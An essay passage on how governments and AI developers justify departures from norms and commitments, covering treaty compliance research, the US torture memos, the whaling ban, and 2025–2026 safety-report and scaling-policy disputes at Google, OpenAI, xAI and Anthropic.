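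Runtown is weak evidence for this stronger claim. The town might have built the hall even if nobody had mentioned the school. To show that the talk mattered, Brunsson would need similar towns where politicians made no promises about a school and voters therefore kept pressing until they got one. Christensen and colleagues also object that he looks only at the short run, although talk can lead to action over time. For instance, the equality council might publish figures that embarrass managers into hiring more women. The result probably depends largely on whether the people who wanted action keep asking for it after they hear the speech.

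### When everyone says the right thing

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner are similarly sceptical, but for a different reason. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they assume that governments act rationally in their own interest. They argue that we can learn very little from moral and legal language, because it is so easy to use that cooperative and uncooperative governments will both use it.

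Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all governments reliably keep their agreements and half do not. A government loses 5 if others write it off as unreliable and 1 if it makes a principled speech. If silence would mark a government as unreliable, both kinds will make the speech, since staying silent would lose them more. A listener who thought the odds were even beforehand should still think so afterwards, because the speech carries no information about which kind of government is speaking.

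This is a problem for anyone who treats effort as evidence. If the speech takes 4 units of effort, both kinds of government make it, and if it takes 6, neither does. It distinguishes them only if it takes more effort from the unreliable ones, say 6 units rather than 3. A detailed claim that outsiders can check might meet this condition. But greater effort can also be a sign of a less honest government. A government with much to hide may lose the equivalent of 8 units if others stop trusting it, while an honest one would lose 5. If the excuse takes 6 units of effort from either, only the government with something to hide will make it.

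Nineteenth-century lenders had good reason to discount weak governments' promises. Krasner describes how Greece, on becoming independent in 1832, received a loan guaranteed by Britain, France and Russia, pledged to repay it before spending its treasury's receipts on anything else, and then defaulted. After Greece lost a war with Turkey in 1897, its creditors wanted more than another pledge. A commission of foreign representatives took control of revenues including those from the state monopolies on salt, matches and playing cards and from customs at the port of Piraeus. The Ottoman Empire had accepted a similar arrangement in 1881, and by 1912 the bondholders' administration there, which collected taxes itself, had more than eight thousand employees.

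Goldsmith and Posner accept that talk can help governments that already want to cooperate agree on what will count as cooperation. Their argument is also strongest at the moment someone speaks. A statement that has no consequences when it is made may have them later if somebody quotes it back, as happened in the rhetorical entrapment of the European Union's reluctant members. The cheap-talk model can't rule this out unless it includes those later listeners.

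### Law as a source of permission

Ian Hurd, another political scientist, rejects the idea that legal justifications are empty, but his account doesn't support the view that they are a sign of restraint either. In *How to Do Things with International Law* (2017), he argues that law empowers governments as well as limiting them. Governments that want to fight can describe their wars as self-defence, as the United States did over Nicaragua, and a war that fits the description gains legitimacy it would not have if there were no rule against force.

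One example, which Hurd also discusses, is American interrogation policy after the attacks of September 2001. The CIA wanted legal assurance before it used harsh methods on prisoners. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers supplied a long memorandum that interpreted the ban on torture very narrowly, so that physical pain would count only if it matched the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death. The agency then waterboarded prisoners with legal approval. This was an effortful justification, and the officials who asked for it clearly took the law seriously. But it helped them do what the norm forbids, since some officers might have refused to act without it.

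Withholding permission can also stop people who need it. In June 2004 Goldsmith himself, by then head of the office that had issued the memorandum, withdrew it. The CIA suspended its harshest techniques the same month, and resumed using some of them after it obtained new legal assurances. The law did restrain the CIA, but rather briefly. Hurd argues more broadly that sorting conduct into compliance and violation misses part of what happens, because governments help settle what a rule permits when they argue about it. A successful excuse may leave the rule in good standing while allowing more of the conduct it was meant to prevent.

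### Do governments behave differently after signing?

Political scientists have also tried to measure whether public commitments change conduct. Human rights treaties are a natural test, because many governments have signed them and enforcement is usually weak. Signing alone is weak evidence of how a government behaves. By September 1987, according to Krasner's count, the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 existing United Nations human rights instruments, the United States six and Switzerland eight.

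Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, used data from 1976 to 1999 to compare treaty ratification with a five-point measure of government repression, which covers abuses such as torture, political imprisonment and killings. They found what they called a "paradox of empty promises". Governments often ratified treaties for show, and ratification sometimes went together with worse treatment of their citizens. But governments with closer links to international civil society, such as human rights organisations, tended to treat people better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui attribute this partly to the treaties, which had helped make human rights a legitimate demand everywhere. If they are right, a treaty ratified for show can still do some good, because it helps other people press the government to treat its citizens better.

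The finding that repression sometimes got worse is less certain. It relies on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, and the political scientist Christopher Fariss later argued that such monitors had begun to look harder and report abuses that earlier monitors would have missed. A government could therefore appear to get worse without changing. When Fariss adjusted for this, he found that ratification was associated with better treatment, though this doesn't show whether the treaties caused the improvement.

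The best-known exchange on causation concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, found in 2000 that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions, and concluded that the commitment had constrained them. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that these governments might have behaved the same way without accepting it. The Fund had advised members to accept the article only once they were unlikely to need restrictions.

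An invented example shows how large this screening effect can be. Of 100 countries, 40 have officials determined to keep payments free. These 40 impose restrictions in 10 per cent of years and the other 60 in 60 per cent of years, whether or not they sign the treaty. If 36 of the determined countries sign and only four of the others do, the signatories will impose restrictions in 15 per cent of years and the non-signatories in about 57 per cent, so the treaty will look very effective even though it has no effect.

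A researcher could correct for this by comparing equally determined countries, but determination is hard to observe. Von Stein built a statistical model to estimate such hidden influences from the pattern of who signs and who complies. She found that the commitment had little constraining power of its own once she accounted for them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. In the invented example, if signing also halves each signatory's rate of restrictions, the signatories' rate falls from 15 to 7.5 per cent. Most of the gap between them and the non-signatories still comes from screening, but the treaty has prevented half of the restrictions that signatories would have imposed. Evidence that a treaty screens therefore does not show that it fails to constrain. Simmons and Hopkins also criticised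 von Stein's model for relying on strong assumptions about how the hidden influences are distributed, and argued that selection explained little of the difference between her results and Simmons's.

They preferred to match signatories with non-signatories that were similar in measurable ways, and on that comparison the treaty still had an effect. Matching needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the data, but it cannot match countries on something nobody has measured, which was von Stein's original worry. There is a fair case that Article VIII constrained some governments, but considerable doubt about how much.

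High compliance can also mislead when a treaty requires little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that governments generally keep their treaties, but pointed out that governments also write them, and often promise little more than they would have done anyway. If a country is going to cut its sulphur emissions by 30 per cent because it is closing old power stations, it will comply perfectly with a treaty that requires a 30 per cent cut, but the treaty will have changed nothing. They called for attention to a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would otherwise do. Shallowness is a separate problem from screening, which concerns who signs, and a commitment can have both.

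The depth of a commitment complicates the sceptics' case against excuses too. A treaty that requires no change in conduct leaves its members with nothing to excuse, so a treaty with many violations and many embarrassed explanations may be changing more conduct than one that every member keeps. Suppose ten countries promise to cut emissions by 30 points more than they had planned. Four do it, and six make only the cuts they had planned and explain themselves at length. Only 40 per cent of the countries comply, but the average cut is 12 points deeper than it would have been.

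Simmons later studied when human rights treaties matter. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), she argues that they work mainly inside countries, by putting reforms on the agenda, giving lawyers something to cite in court and helping citizens organise around a demand. If so, treaties should matter least in stable democracies, which mostly protect the rights already, and in stable dictatorships, where citizens who organise go to prison. Simmons found the strongest effects in countries between these extremes, which had some experience of democracy and rights still to gain. For torture, reasonably independent courts also seemed to matter.

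Israel is one of her examples. It ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1991. Local groups repeatedly challenged the security service's interrogation methods in court, and the government spent years having to defend them as necessary and lawful. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that the service had no authority to use physical means such as violent shaking. But the judgment rested largely on the limits of the service's powers under Israeli law, so the treaty may have contributed less than the lawyers and the court did.

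The evidence from dictatorships is much less encouraging. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, asked whether international law simply needed more time to influence repressive autocrats. They found no sign that treaty commitments improved conduct in the most repressive states, even many years later.

### The disagreement over Helsinki

In 1975 the Soviet Union, its allies and the West signed the Helsinki Final Act. Krasner describes it as a bargain in which the Soviet side nominally accepted some human rights principles, including freedom of thought and religion, and the West recognised Europe's existing borders and governments. The Final Act also endorsed non-intervention, so each side had a principle to cite when the other complained, which makes the agreement look like organized hypocrisy from the start.

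Dissidents then began to quote the document. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report on Soviet violations of it. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents, among them the playwright Václav Havel, issued Charter 77, which listed rights their government had formally recognised but denied in practice. The authorities responded much as a sceptic would predict. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982 with most of its members in prison or abroad. Havel also went to prison, but he became president of Czechoslovakia at the end of 1989.

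The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Helsinki Final Act helped bring down the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989, by giving dissidents a common language, Western allies and a standard that their governments had publicly accepted. A follower of Krasner would instead credit failing economies and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to send troops to save those governments. Both can accept that norms shaped what Soviet leaders signed in 1975 and how they later defended themselves. They disagree about whether those leaders, and the governments that depended on them, would have acted differently between 1975 and 1989 if they had never made the commitments in the Final Act.

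## Which justifications strengthen a norm and which weaken it?

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that whether an argument about a norm strengthens or weakens it depends largely on what is being disputed. They expect applicatory contestation, over whether and how a norm fits a case, to do little harm and often some good. For example, when European governments delayed admitting Poland and Hungary to the European Union, they never disputed that European democracies could join. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect lasting damage from justificatory contestation, which is over whether anyone should have the norm at all. Józef Beck contested a norm in this way when he ended Poland's cooperation with the League of Nations and attacked the minority treaties themselves as unfair.

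Nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, so people have to argue about how it applies, and each argument they settle makes the rule more precise. For example, when other governments rejected Bernard Kouchner's attempt to apply the Responsibility to Protect to cyclone-hit Myanmar, they made clear that the doctrine does not generally cover natural disasters. Arguments over the norm itself are more dangerous because a norm binds people only while they believe they owe one another compliance. If many of them come to doubt this, they stop describing breaches as breaches, critics lose their grounds for complaint, and noncompliance spreads. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann therefore count a norm as stable if people still describe breaches as breaches and compliance remains comparatively high.

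Their main example of damage is the ban on commercial whaling, which the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982 with exemptions for scientific research and aboriginal communities. At first, the main disputes were about the exemptions. Japan killed whales under research permits and went to great lengths to argue that this was legal. From the 1990s, more governments attacked the ban itself. Its supporters had presented it as a temporary measure while scientists estimated how many whales were left, and some populations turned out not to be endangered. Several Caribbean and African governments defended a right to use their own natural resources, and opponents of the ban accused Western environmentalists of deciding what the rest of the world could eat. In 2006 the whaling side won a vote on a declaration against the ban, but it remained far short of the three-quarters majority needed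 to lift it.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that the ban on commercial whaling had lost much of its validity by 2013, but that whaling had not increased dramatically. Japan's later conduct shows an even wider gap between a norm's standing and its effects. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic permits were not for scientific research. Japan rejected the ban in 2019, when it left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. But it also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had killed 333 minke whales in its final season, and it has since killed fewer whales a year than it did under the research permits, when it was still offering elaborate justifications. Falling demand for whale meat probably explains much of this decline.

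### Why critics turn against the norm itself

If justificatory contestation does more damage, it matters why people resort to it. In the whaling case, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame a political backlash and the lack of a body to settle disputes about what the ban required. American threats of sanctions and campaigners' attacks on whaling ships provoked the backlash, which made whaling a matter of principle in countries where it hardly mattered economically.

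*Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) describes a similar escalation over the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes atrocities when national courts cannot or will not. In 2008 the Court's prosecutor sought the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The African Union asked the UN Security Council to suspend the case because it was undermining peace efforts in Darfur, but the Council only took note of the request. African governments later proposed letting the General Assembly suspend cases when the Council failed to act, but could not win a majority. In 2009 the African Union told its members not to help arrest al-Bashir, and some governments began calling the Court colonial. Burundi left it in 2017.

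Sudan and Kenya had an obvious interest in attacking a court that was pursuing their leaders. Lesch and colleagues think this interest cannot explain why governments that faced no such charges joined in, and they point to frustration at being ignored. Two cases are not proof, but the distinction between types of contestation has broader support. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to stay robust when challengers disputed only their application, as long as the dispute did not become permanent. Causation may partly run the other way, since attacking a norm openly is safer once it has started to lose support.

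AI safety commitments have little protection against this sort of escalation. No court or committee has the authority to decide what "frontier" means, so disputes over it can go on indefinitely.

### How the audience replies

Other people can accept or reject an excuse. Stimmer (2019), in *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, classifies disputes by whether governments end up agreeing on the reason given, the act, both or neither.

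| Outcome | Do they agree on the reason? | Do they agree on the act? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clarification | Yes | Yes | Using force in self-defence against terrorists |
| Norm recognition | Yes | No | The dispute before the 2003 invasion of Iraq |
| Norm neglect | No | Yes | The 2011 no-fly zone over Libya |
| Norm impasse | No | No | Kosovo's independence |

Before the invasion of Iraq, governments agreed that Security Council resolutions determined whether force was legal, but disagreed about whether those resolutions permitted the war. Over Libya, supporters of a no-fly zone spoke of protecting civilians, while China let the resolution pass and stressed that the Arab League had asked for it. The no-fly zone went ahead, but this did little to settle which principle had justified it. Over Kosovo, one side appealed to self-determination and the other to Serbia's territorial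 integrity, and neither accepted the other's principle or conclusion. Clarification can also mean that governments agree an excuse is bad. Stimmer counts the American reinterpretation of torture as clarification of this kind, because other governments rejected it and the United States eventually gave it up.

How a justification affects a norm depends heavily on how other states respond, as claims of self-defence against terrorists show. On 1 October 1985 Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Tunisia was sheltering people who organised attacks on Israelis. The Security Council condemned the raid as armed aggression by fourteen votes to none, with the United States abstaining. In October 2001 the United States gave much the same reason for attacking al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan. By then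 the Council had affirmed the right of self-defence in resolutions about the September 11 attacks, and NATO had invoked its mutual-defence clause for the first time. Few governments objected.

The cases also differ in that the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and the United States was far more powerful than Israel and had widespread sympathy. But these differences affected the rule mainly through how other governments responded. Their response in 1985 reaffirmed a narrow right of self-defence, while their response in 2001 widened it. The United States and others have since relied on the wider version to justify strikes in Syria. So a rejected excuse can strengthen a norm more than an accepted one, because governments also learn from an accepted excuse which violations others will tolerate.

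### The torture memos

The Justice Department lawyers who cleared the CIA's interrogation methods in 2002 did not dispute the ban on torture. The UN Convention against Torture defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering for purposes such as obtaining information. The lawyers concentrated on the word "severe". They took its meaning from American statutes on health benefits, which list severe pain as a symptom of a medical emergency, and concluded that the pain had to be like that of organ failure or death. They required psychological harm to last for months or years. They also argued that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain was not committing torture unless the pain was his precise objective. This argument excuses nearly everyone the Convention was meant to cover, since interrogators usually inflict pain as a means of getting information.

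All of that was applicatory contestation, at least in form. But the lawyers also argued that Congress could not stop the president, as commander in chief, from ordering such interrogations in wartime. Other memos contained arguments that the laws of war did not protect "enemy combatants" and that human rights obligations did not apply in places such as Guantanamo Bay. The Convention allows no exceptions, even in war or emergency, so claiming a wartime exception disputes the ban itself. Lesch and colleagues conclude that the memos disguised an attack on the norm as a dispute about its application. Sorting excuses into the two types therefore requires asking how much of the norm would remain if everyone accepted the argument.

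The memos were also secret. President Bush said publicly that "This country doesn't torture", and the public saw the 2002 memo only after it leaked in June 2004. Until then, the lawyers' work could not confirm the norm to anyone outside the government and served mainly as permission inside it. The CIA held 119 people in its secret programme and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on 39 of them.

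The political scientist Zoltán Búzás uses the term "evasion" for cases where governments obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. His book *Evading International Norms* (2021) discusses France's expulsion of Roma migrants as an example. In August 2010 the interior ministry ordered officials to clear illegal camps, with priority given to Roma camps. When the order leaked, the ministry replaced it with one that covered illegal camps regardless of who lived in them. The European Commission threatened legal action over France's procedures for expelling EU citizens, then dropped the threat after France promised to amend its laws. French police continued to clear Roma camps.

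Evasion differs from decoupling because the French government did change its practice, though only just enough to fit the rules. The law constrained the government enough to make it rewrite an order, but this did little for people losing their homes. The American lawyers tried something similar, but their definition of torture could not justify the CIA's methods. Most experts now regard those methods as torture under the Convention's ordinary wording, so the memos failed as evasion, although they did give the CIA permission to act.

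### Did the ban on torture recover?

In *Norm Regress* (2009), the political scientist Ryder McKeown argued that even a norm people have long taken for granted can decline once influential people challenge it. Defenders may restore most of the norm's strength, but norms "will always lose some salience just in virtue of being publicly challenged". On this view, even a failed justification of torture weakens the norm against it, because torture becomes a subject on which respectable people disagree.

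American public opinion partly supports McKeown. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who thought torturing suspected terrorists for important information was often or sometimes justified rose from 43 per cent in July 2004 to 53 per cent in August 2011, more than two years after the government had abandoned the programme. Fear of terrorism and party loyalty may account for much of the change, but support for torture should have fallen if the rejection of the memos had fully restored the norm.

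The official position recovered much better. The Justice Department replaced the 2002 definition in December 2004, although its lawyers added in a footnote that they did not expect their earlier conclusions about interrogation to change. Congress banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment in 2005. In 2006 a large American delegation defended US interrogation policies in Geneva before the Committee against Torture, the independent experts who monitor the Convention. The Committee rejected the narrow definition and told the United States to abandon methods including waterboarding. The Americans disputed the Committee's authority but kept taking part in its reviews. Lesch and colleagues found that American challenges to the norm declined after these meetings and had almost disappeared by 2008. President Obama withdrew the remaining legal opinions in January 2009.

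Lesch and colleagues give the Committee part of the credit, because it reviewed every member on equal terms and gave the Americans a place to argue. Other explanations are at least as plausible. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva Conventions' minimum protections covered al-Qaeda prisoners. America's allies had never supported its position, and some officials doubted that the techniques worked. The CIA had also stopped waterboarding in 2003, before the public had seen the memos or anyone could reject them.

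The recovery has nevertheless survived a direct challenge. In 2015 Congress restricted interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. Donald Trump then openly rejected the norm by campaigning to bring back waterboarding and worse, but he left the law in place when he took office. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that scholars declare norms dead too readily, partly because they treat each one as separate from the larger structures that support it. The torture ban fits this argument well because it appears in human rights treaties, the laws of war and many countries' criminal codes, and the memo writers would have had to overcome all of these to end the ban.

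But survival is a low standard for a norm. In 2009 the Obama administration announced that it would not prosecute interrogators who had relied in good faith on the department's advice, and in 2012 it closed its last investigations into prisoners' deaths without bringing charges. The government still let the memos protect past conduct, even though it rejected them as a guide to future conduct. An official deciding whether to rely on a doubtful legal opinion would probably care more about that protection than about whether the government later rejected the opinion.

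### Testing excuses on the public

Historical cases rarely show what would have happened without the excuse. Researchers can test this by randomly varying the excuse, but they usually have to study individuals judging other individuals.

In *Justifying Dissent* (2023), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and colleagues asked American liberals whether they would post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police, an unpopular opinion in their circles. Some were offered a version implying that they had read credible scientific evidence before taking this position, and others a version without that implication. People were more willing to post the version with the rationale. Other liberals who saw the tweets thought people who gave the rationale were less prejudiced and punished them less. In similar experiments with conservatives, a rationale also made it easier to express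 anti-immigrant views.

In these experiments, then, an available excuse made each breach of the norm less damaging to the person who committed it and led more people to breach it. Both effects support the view that legal justifications act as permission. Readers still needed the rationale before they would forgive the author, so they clearly recognised a norm. But an observer who took the rationale as a sign that the norm was working would have missed that more people were breaking it.

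Excuses are less effective after an accusation of hypocrisy. Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin, in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), ran survey experiments in which the United States criticised another country and that country replied by pointing to American misdeeds. The reply reduced Americans' support for their government's position and for punishing the other country with measures such as sanctions. The reply was more effective when the American misdeed was similar and recent, and it mattered little which country made the accusation. Responses from the US government did little to restore support.

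The two studies concern different people and different norms, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. An excuse may persuade best when it appears to be the reason someone acted, and much less when it appears to be a reply to getting caught. If so, a government or company that expects criticism has good reason to publish its rationale in advance. Chow and Levin's results also show that hypocrisy can constrain a government by reducing its own citizens' support for punishing others. But this weakens its ability to enforce the norm abroad, which may benefit a foreign government that is violating human rights.

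### When governments stop making excuses

Spektor (2026), in *The World Will Come to Miss Western Hypocrisy*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that openly disregarding norms is worse than making excuses for violating them. Weaker countries can quote a powerful country's principles back at it if it claims to act on them. When critics cited American commitments to due process in objecting to American drone strikes, Washington narrowed its targeting criteria and accepted more scrutiny. A country that claims only to be pursuing its interests cannot be a hypocrite, and others can restrain it only with power of their own. Spektor made a more hopeful version of the case in the same magazine in 2023, arguing that governments concede a principle matters when they make excuses for violating it, and that critics can sometimes shame them into doing better.

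In *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, Farrell (2013) presented an argument he had made with Martha Finnemore that leakers such as Edward Snowden threatened American power by documenting how far the government's conduct departed from its rhetoric. The worry then was that nobody would believe the rhetoric, but Spektor thinks the Trump administration has largely stopped using it.

He compares two disputes with Brazil. In the early 2000s Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies at the World Trade Organization, won, and obtained concessions within rules that both countries accepted. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on Brazil in retaliation for the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro, and Brazil responded by trading more with China and hinting that it might use its rare-earth reserves as leverage. The comparison is good evidence that disputes go differently without shared rules,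 but weaker evidence for the power of principle, because the United States kept many of the cotton subsidies for years after losing. In 2010 it agreed to pay Brazil about $147 million a year, but only after Brazil had won permission to retaliate and published a list of American goods to tax. The rules gave Brazil the right to make that threat, which was much of the reason the United States agreed to pay.

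Spektor also overstates how completely the excuses have disappeared. Trump's February 2025 order imposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court asserted that the Court had no jurisdiction over the United States or Israel, though Spektor writes that Trump did not contest its legal authority. The order that doubled tariffs on India to 50 per cent cited India's purchases of Russian oil, though the essay attributes the tariffs to Trump's irritation over a rejected offer of mediation. These reasons may be pretexts, but courts, allies and journalists can still examine them, and they suggest that even a president who talks bluntly about leverage has lawyers who write justifications for him.

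Not everyone in weaker countries regrets the change. The Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim has said that with Trump "there is no hypocrisy", which he thinks lets countries negotiate without illusions. Millar gives a more general reason to doubt that hypocrisy helps the weak. Its value, and the value of complaining about it, depends on a person's relation to power and the existing order. Someone who accuses a government of hypocrisy endorses the principle it violated and, usually, the system that principle belongs to. The accusation is useful to people who want the system's promises kept, but much less useful to those who want a different system.

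Millar gives the example of Indigenous peoples in Canada. If they call Canada's treatment of them hypocritical, they imply that the country is basically liberal and inclusive but has fallen short of its own standards. But some of them think the state depends on having taken their land, and appealing to its values makes that harder to argue. Accusations of hypocrisy are also easy to turn against the weak. Opponents call climate activists hypocrites for using fossil fuels, although it is hard for anyone to live without fossil fuels while trying to change how everyone lives.

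Arguments about hypocrisy also direct attention to the violator's consistency and away from the harm. Millar cites a 1954 letter to the *New York Times* that condemned the Soviet Union for ratifying the Genocide Convention while persecuting its own peoples. The United States itself did not ratify the convention until 1988. A government can escape that kind of criticism by withdrawing its promise, without helping its victims.

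Millar accepts that shaming governments sometimes improves their conduct, and so disagrees with Spektor mainly about who benefits. Brazil could use trade rules against American cotton subsidies because it wanted the rules and had a tribunal where it could invoke them. People who have no such tribunal, or who never agreed to the rules, lose less when the powerful stop making excuses.

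## How have AI developers explained departures from their safety commitments?

When AI developers depart from a safety commitment, they explain themselves, if at all, to journalists, lawmakers and one another. They have no tribunal like the one that heard Brazil's complaint about cotton. The table lists four cases from 2025 and 2026. A model card or system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

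| Case | Promise | What the company did | Reason it gave | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | A safety report for each significant public release | Published a short report three weeks after release | The release was "experimental" | Applicatory |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1, 2025 | The same | Published no system card | The model was not a frontier model | Applicatory |
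| xAI, 2025 | A safety framework by February, then a finished version by May | Published the finished version in August | None for the missed dates | Absent |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Withdrew the promise | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Mostly justificatory |

### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within a week opened it to anyone with a free account. In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a model card because the release was experimental. She said Google was releasing the model in a limited way to get feedback and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

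The promise to the White House covered significant public releases and made no exception for experiments. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, which was three weeks late by that standard but two months early by Doshi's, since Google didn't declare the model generally available until June. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the card "meager", and Google published a fuller one at the end of the month.

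The 60 British lawmakers wrote their letter in August, in a campaign organised by the protest group PauseAI. By then the report had been public for months, so they were objecting mainly to the precedent. Google denied any breach and said its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Google's earlier documents had mentioned outside testers without naming them, so in answering the accusation it disclosed a detail that the Seoul commitments had called for.

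Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model that November, also as a preview, rather than using the "experimental" excuse again. This is better evidence that the norm constrains Google than anything the company said in April, though California had by then passed SB 53, which requires such reports, and Google may have been preparing to comply.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would get no separate system card because it was not a frontier model. The White House text limits the July 2023 signatories' promises to models more powerful than any "currently released", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, so whether this excuse works depends on what "currently" means. If it means July 2023, the promises plainly covered GPT-4.1, which was much better than GPT-4.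 If it means the day of each release, they probably did not, because stronger models were already on sale.

The second reading would exempt most models. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and six of those 20 models are the most powerful available when released. Only those six would need a report, and a company that stayed in second place could keep releasing dangerous models indefinitely without writing one.

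In April 2025 OpenAI justified not writing a report for GPT-4.1 by saying it was not a frontier model. It had read the promise differently in February, when it published a system card for GPT-4.5 even though the first version of the card described that model as not a frontier model either. OpenAI may have had a principled reason for treating the two differently, since GPT-4.5 was its largest model and GPT-4.1 was initially available only to software developers. In May it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched a web page of safety test results that included the model. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than the company's o3. This defence was more specific than the original one, and outsiders could check it.

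Neither company challenged the norm itself or argued that safety reports were pointless, and both eventually published some of what their critics wanted. But they also claimed the right to decide which models the norm covers.

### What xAI said about its deadlines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the summit in France. It met the date, 10 February 2025, with an eight-page draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. That deadline passed without a new version, and TechCrunch found no acknowledgement of it on the company's official channels.

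In July xAI released Grok 4, then among the most capable models in the world, with no safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised this. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied on social media that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. On 20 August xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a finished framework. xAI appears never to have publicly explained the missed dates.

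xAI probably said nothing because it expected few people to care, as another episode from the same spring suggests. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Within about two days xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions, declared that the change violated its policies, and promised to publish those instructions in future. The company could explain itself quickly when millions of users had noticed something. Far fewer people were waiting for a revised policy document.

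xAI did eventually publish the framework. The expectation that it would may have influenced the decision, but the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect that August, may have mattered more. Because xAI gave no reason, its critics cannot cite its own explanation against it.

### Anthropic's old promise and the new text

Anthropic's explanation was by far the most elaborate of the four. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest safety framework, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, is a set of protections meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, or from stealing its weights. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and planned to define them later. It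 promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards.

Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception, and GovAI traced how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. In the second version of the policy, from October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. So the commitment depended on competitors' behaviour well before 2026, although few readers seem to have understood it that way.

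Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, turned this arrangement round.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Strong safeguards at each new threshold | Existing safeguards, with stronger ones recommended for the whole industry |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Anthropic may weaken its safeguards if rivals are careless | Anthropic will strengthen its safeguards if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful |
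| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Widely understood as a requirement for much more capable models | A recommendation for the industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such requirement |

Two promises to delay remain. Both are in an appendix and concern "highly capable" models. A model originally counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

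Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for rewriting the policy.

The rewrite is also in tension with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not make its risks tolerable. Companies set their own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that a risk is tolerable when rivals are already imposing a similar one. Anthropic did not discuss the Seoul promise when it announced version 3.0.

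### Why Anthropic said it had changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argues, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

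The argument is valid in form, but it depends on how much a pause would increase the risk from other developers, which Anthropic did not estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each add 4 points of risk, for a total of 12, and one of them pauses and adds nothing. If losing its research and example raises the other two to 5 points each, the total falls to 10, but if they rise to 7 each, it grows to 14. Any developer can believe that its own pause would increase the total, and one that wants to keep going has a motive to believe it.

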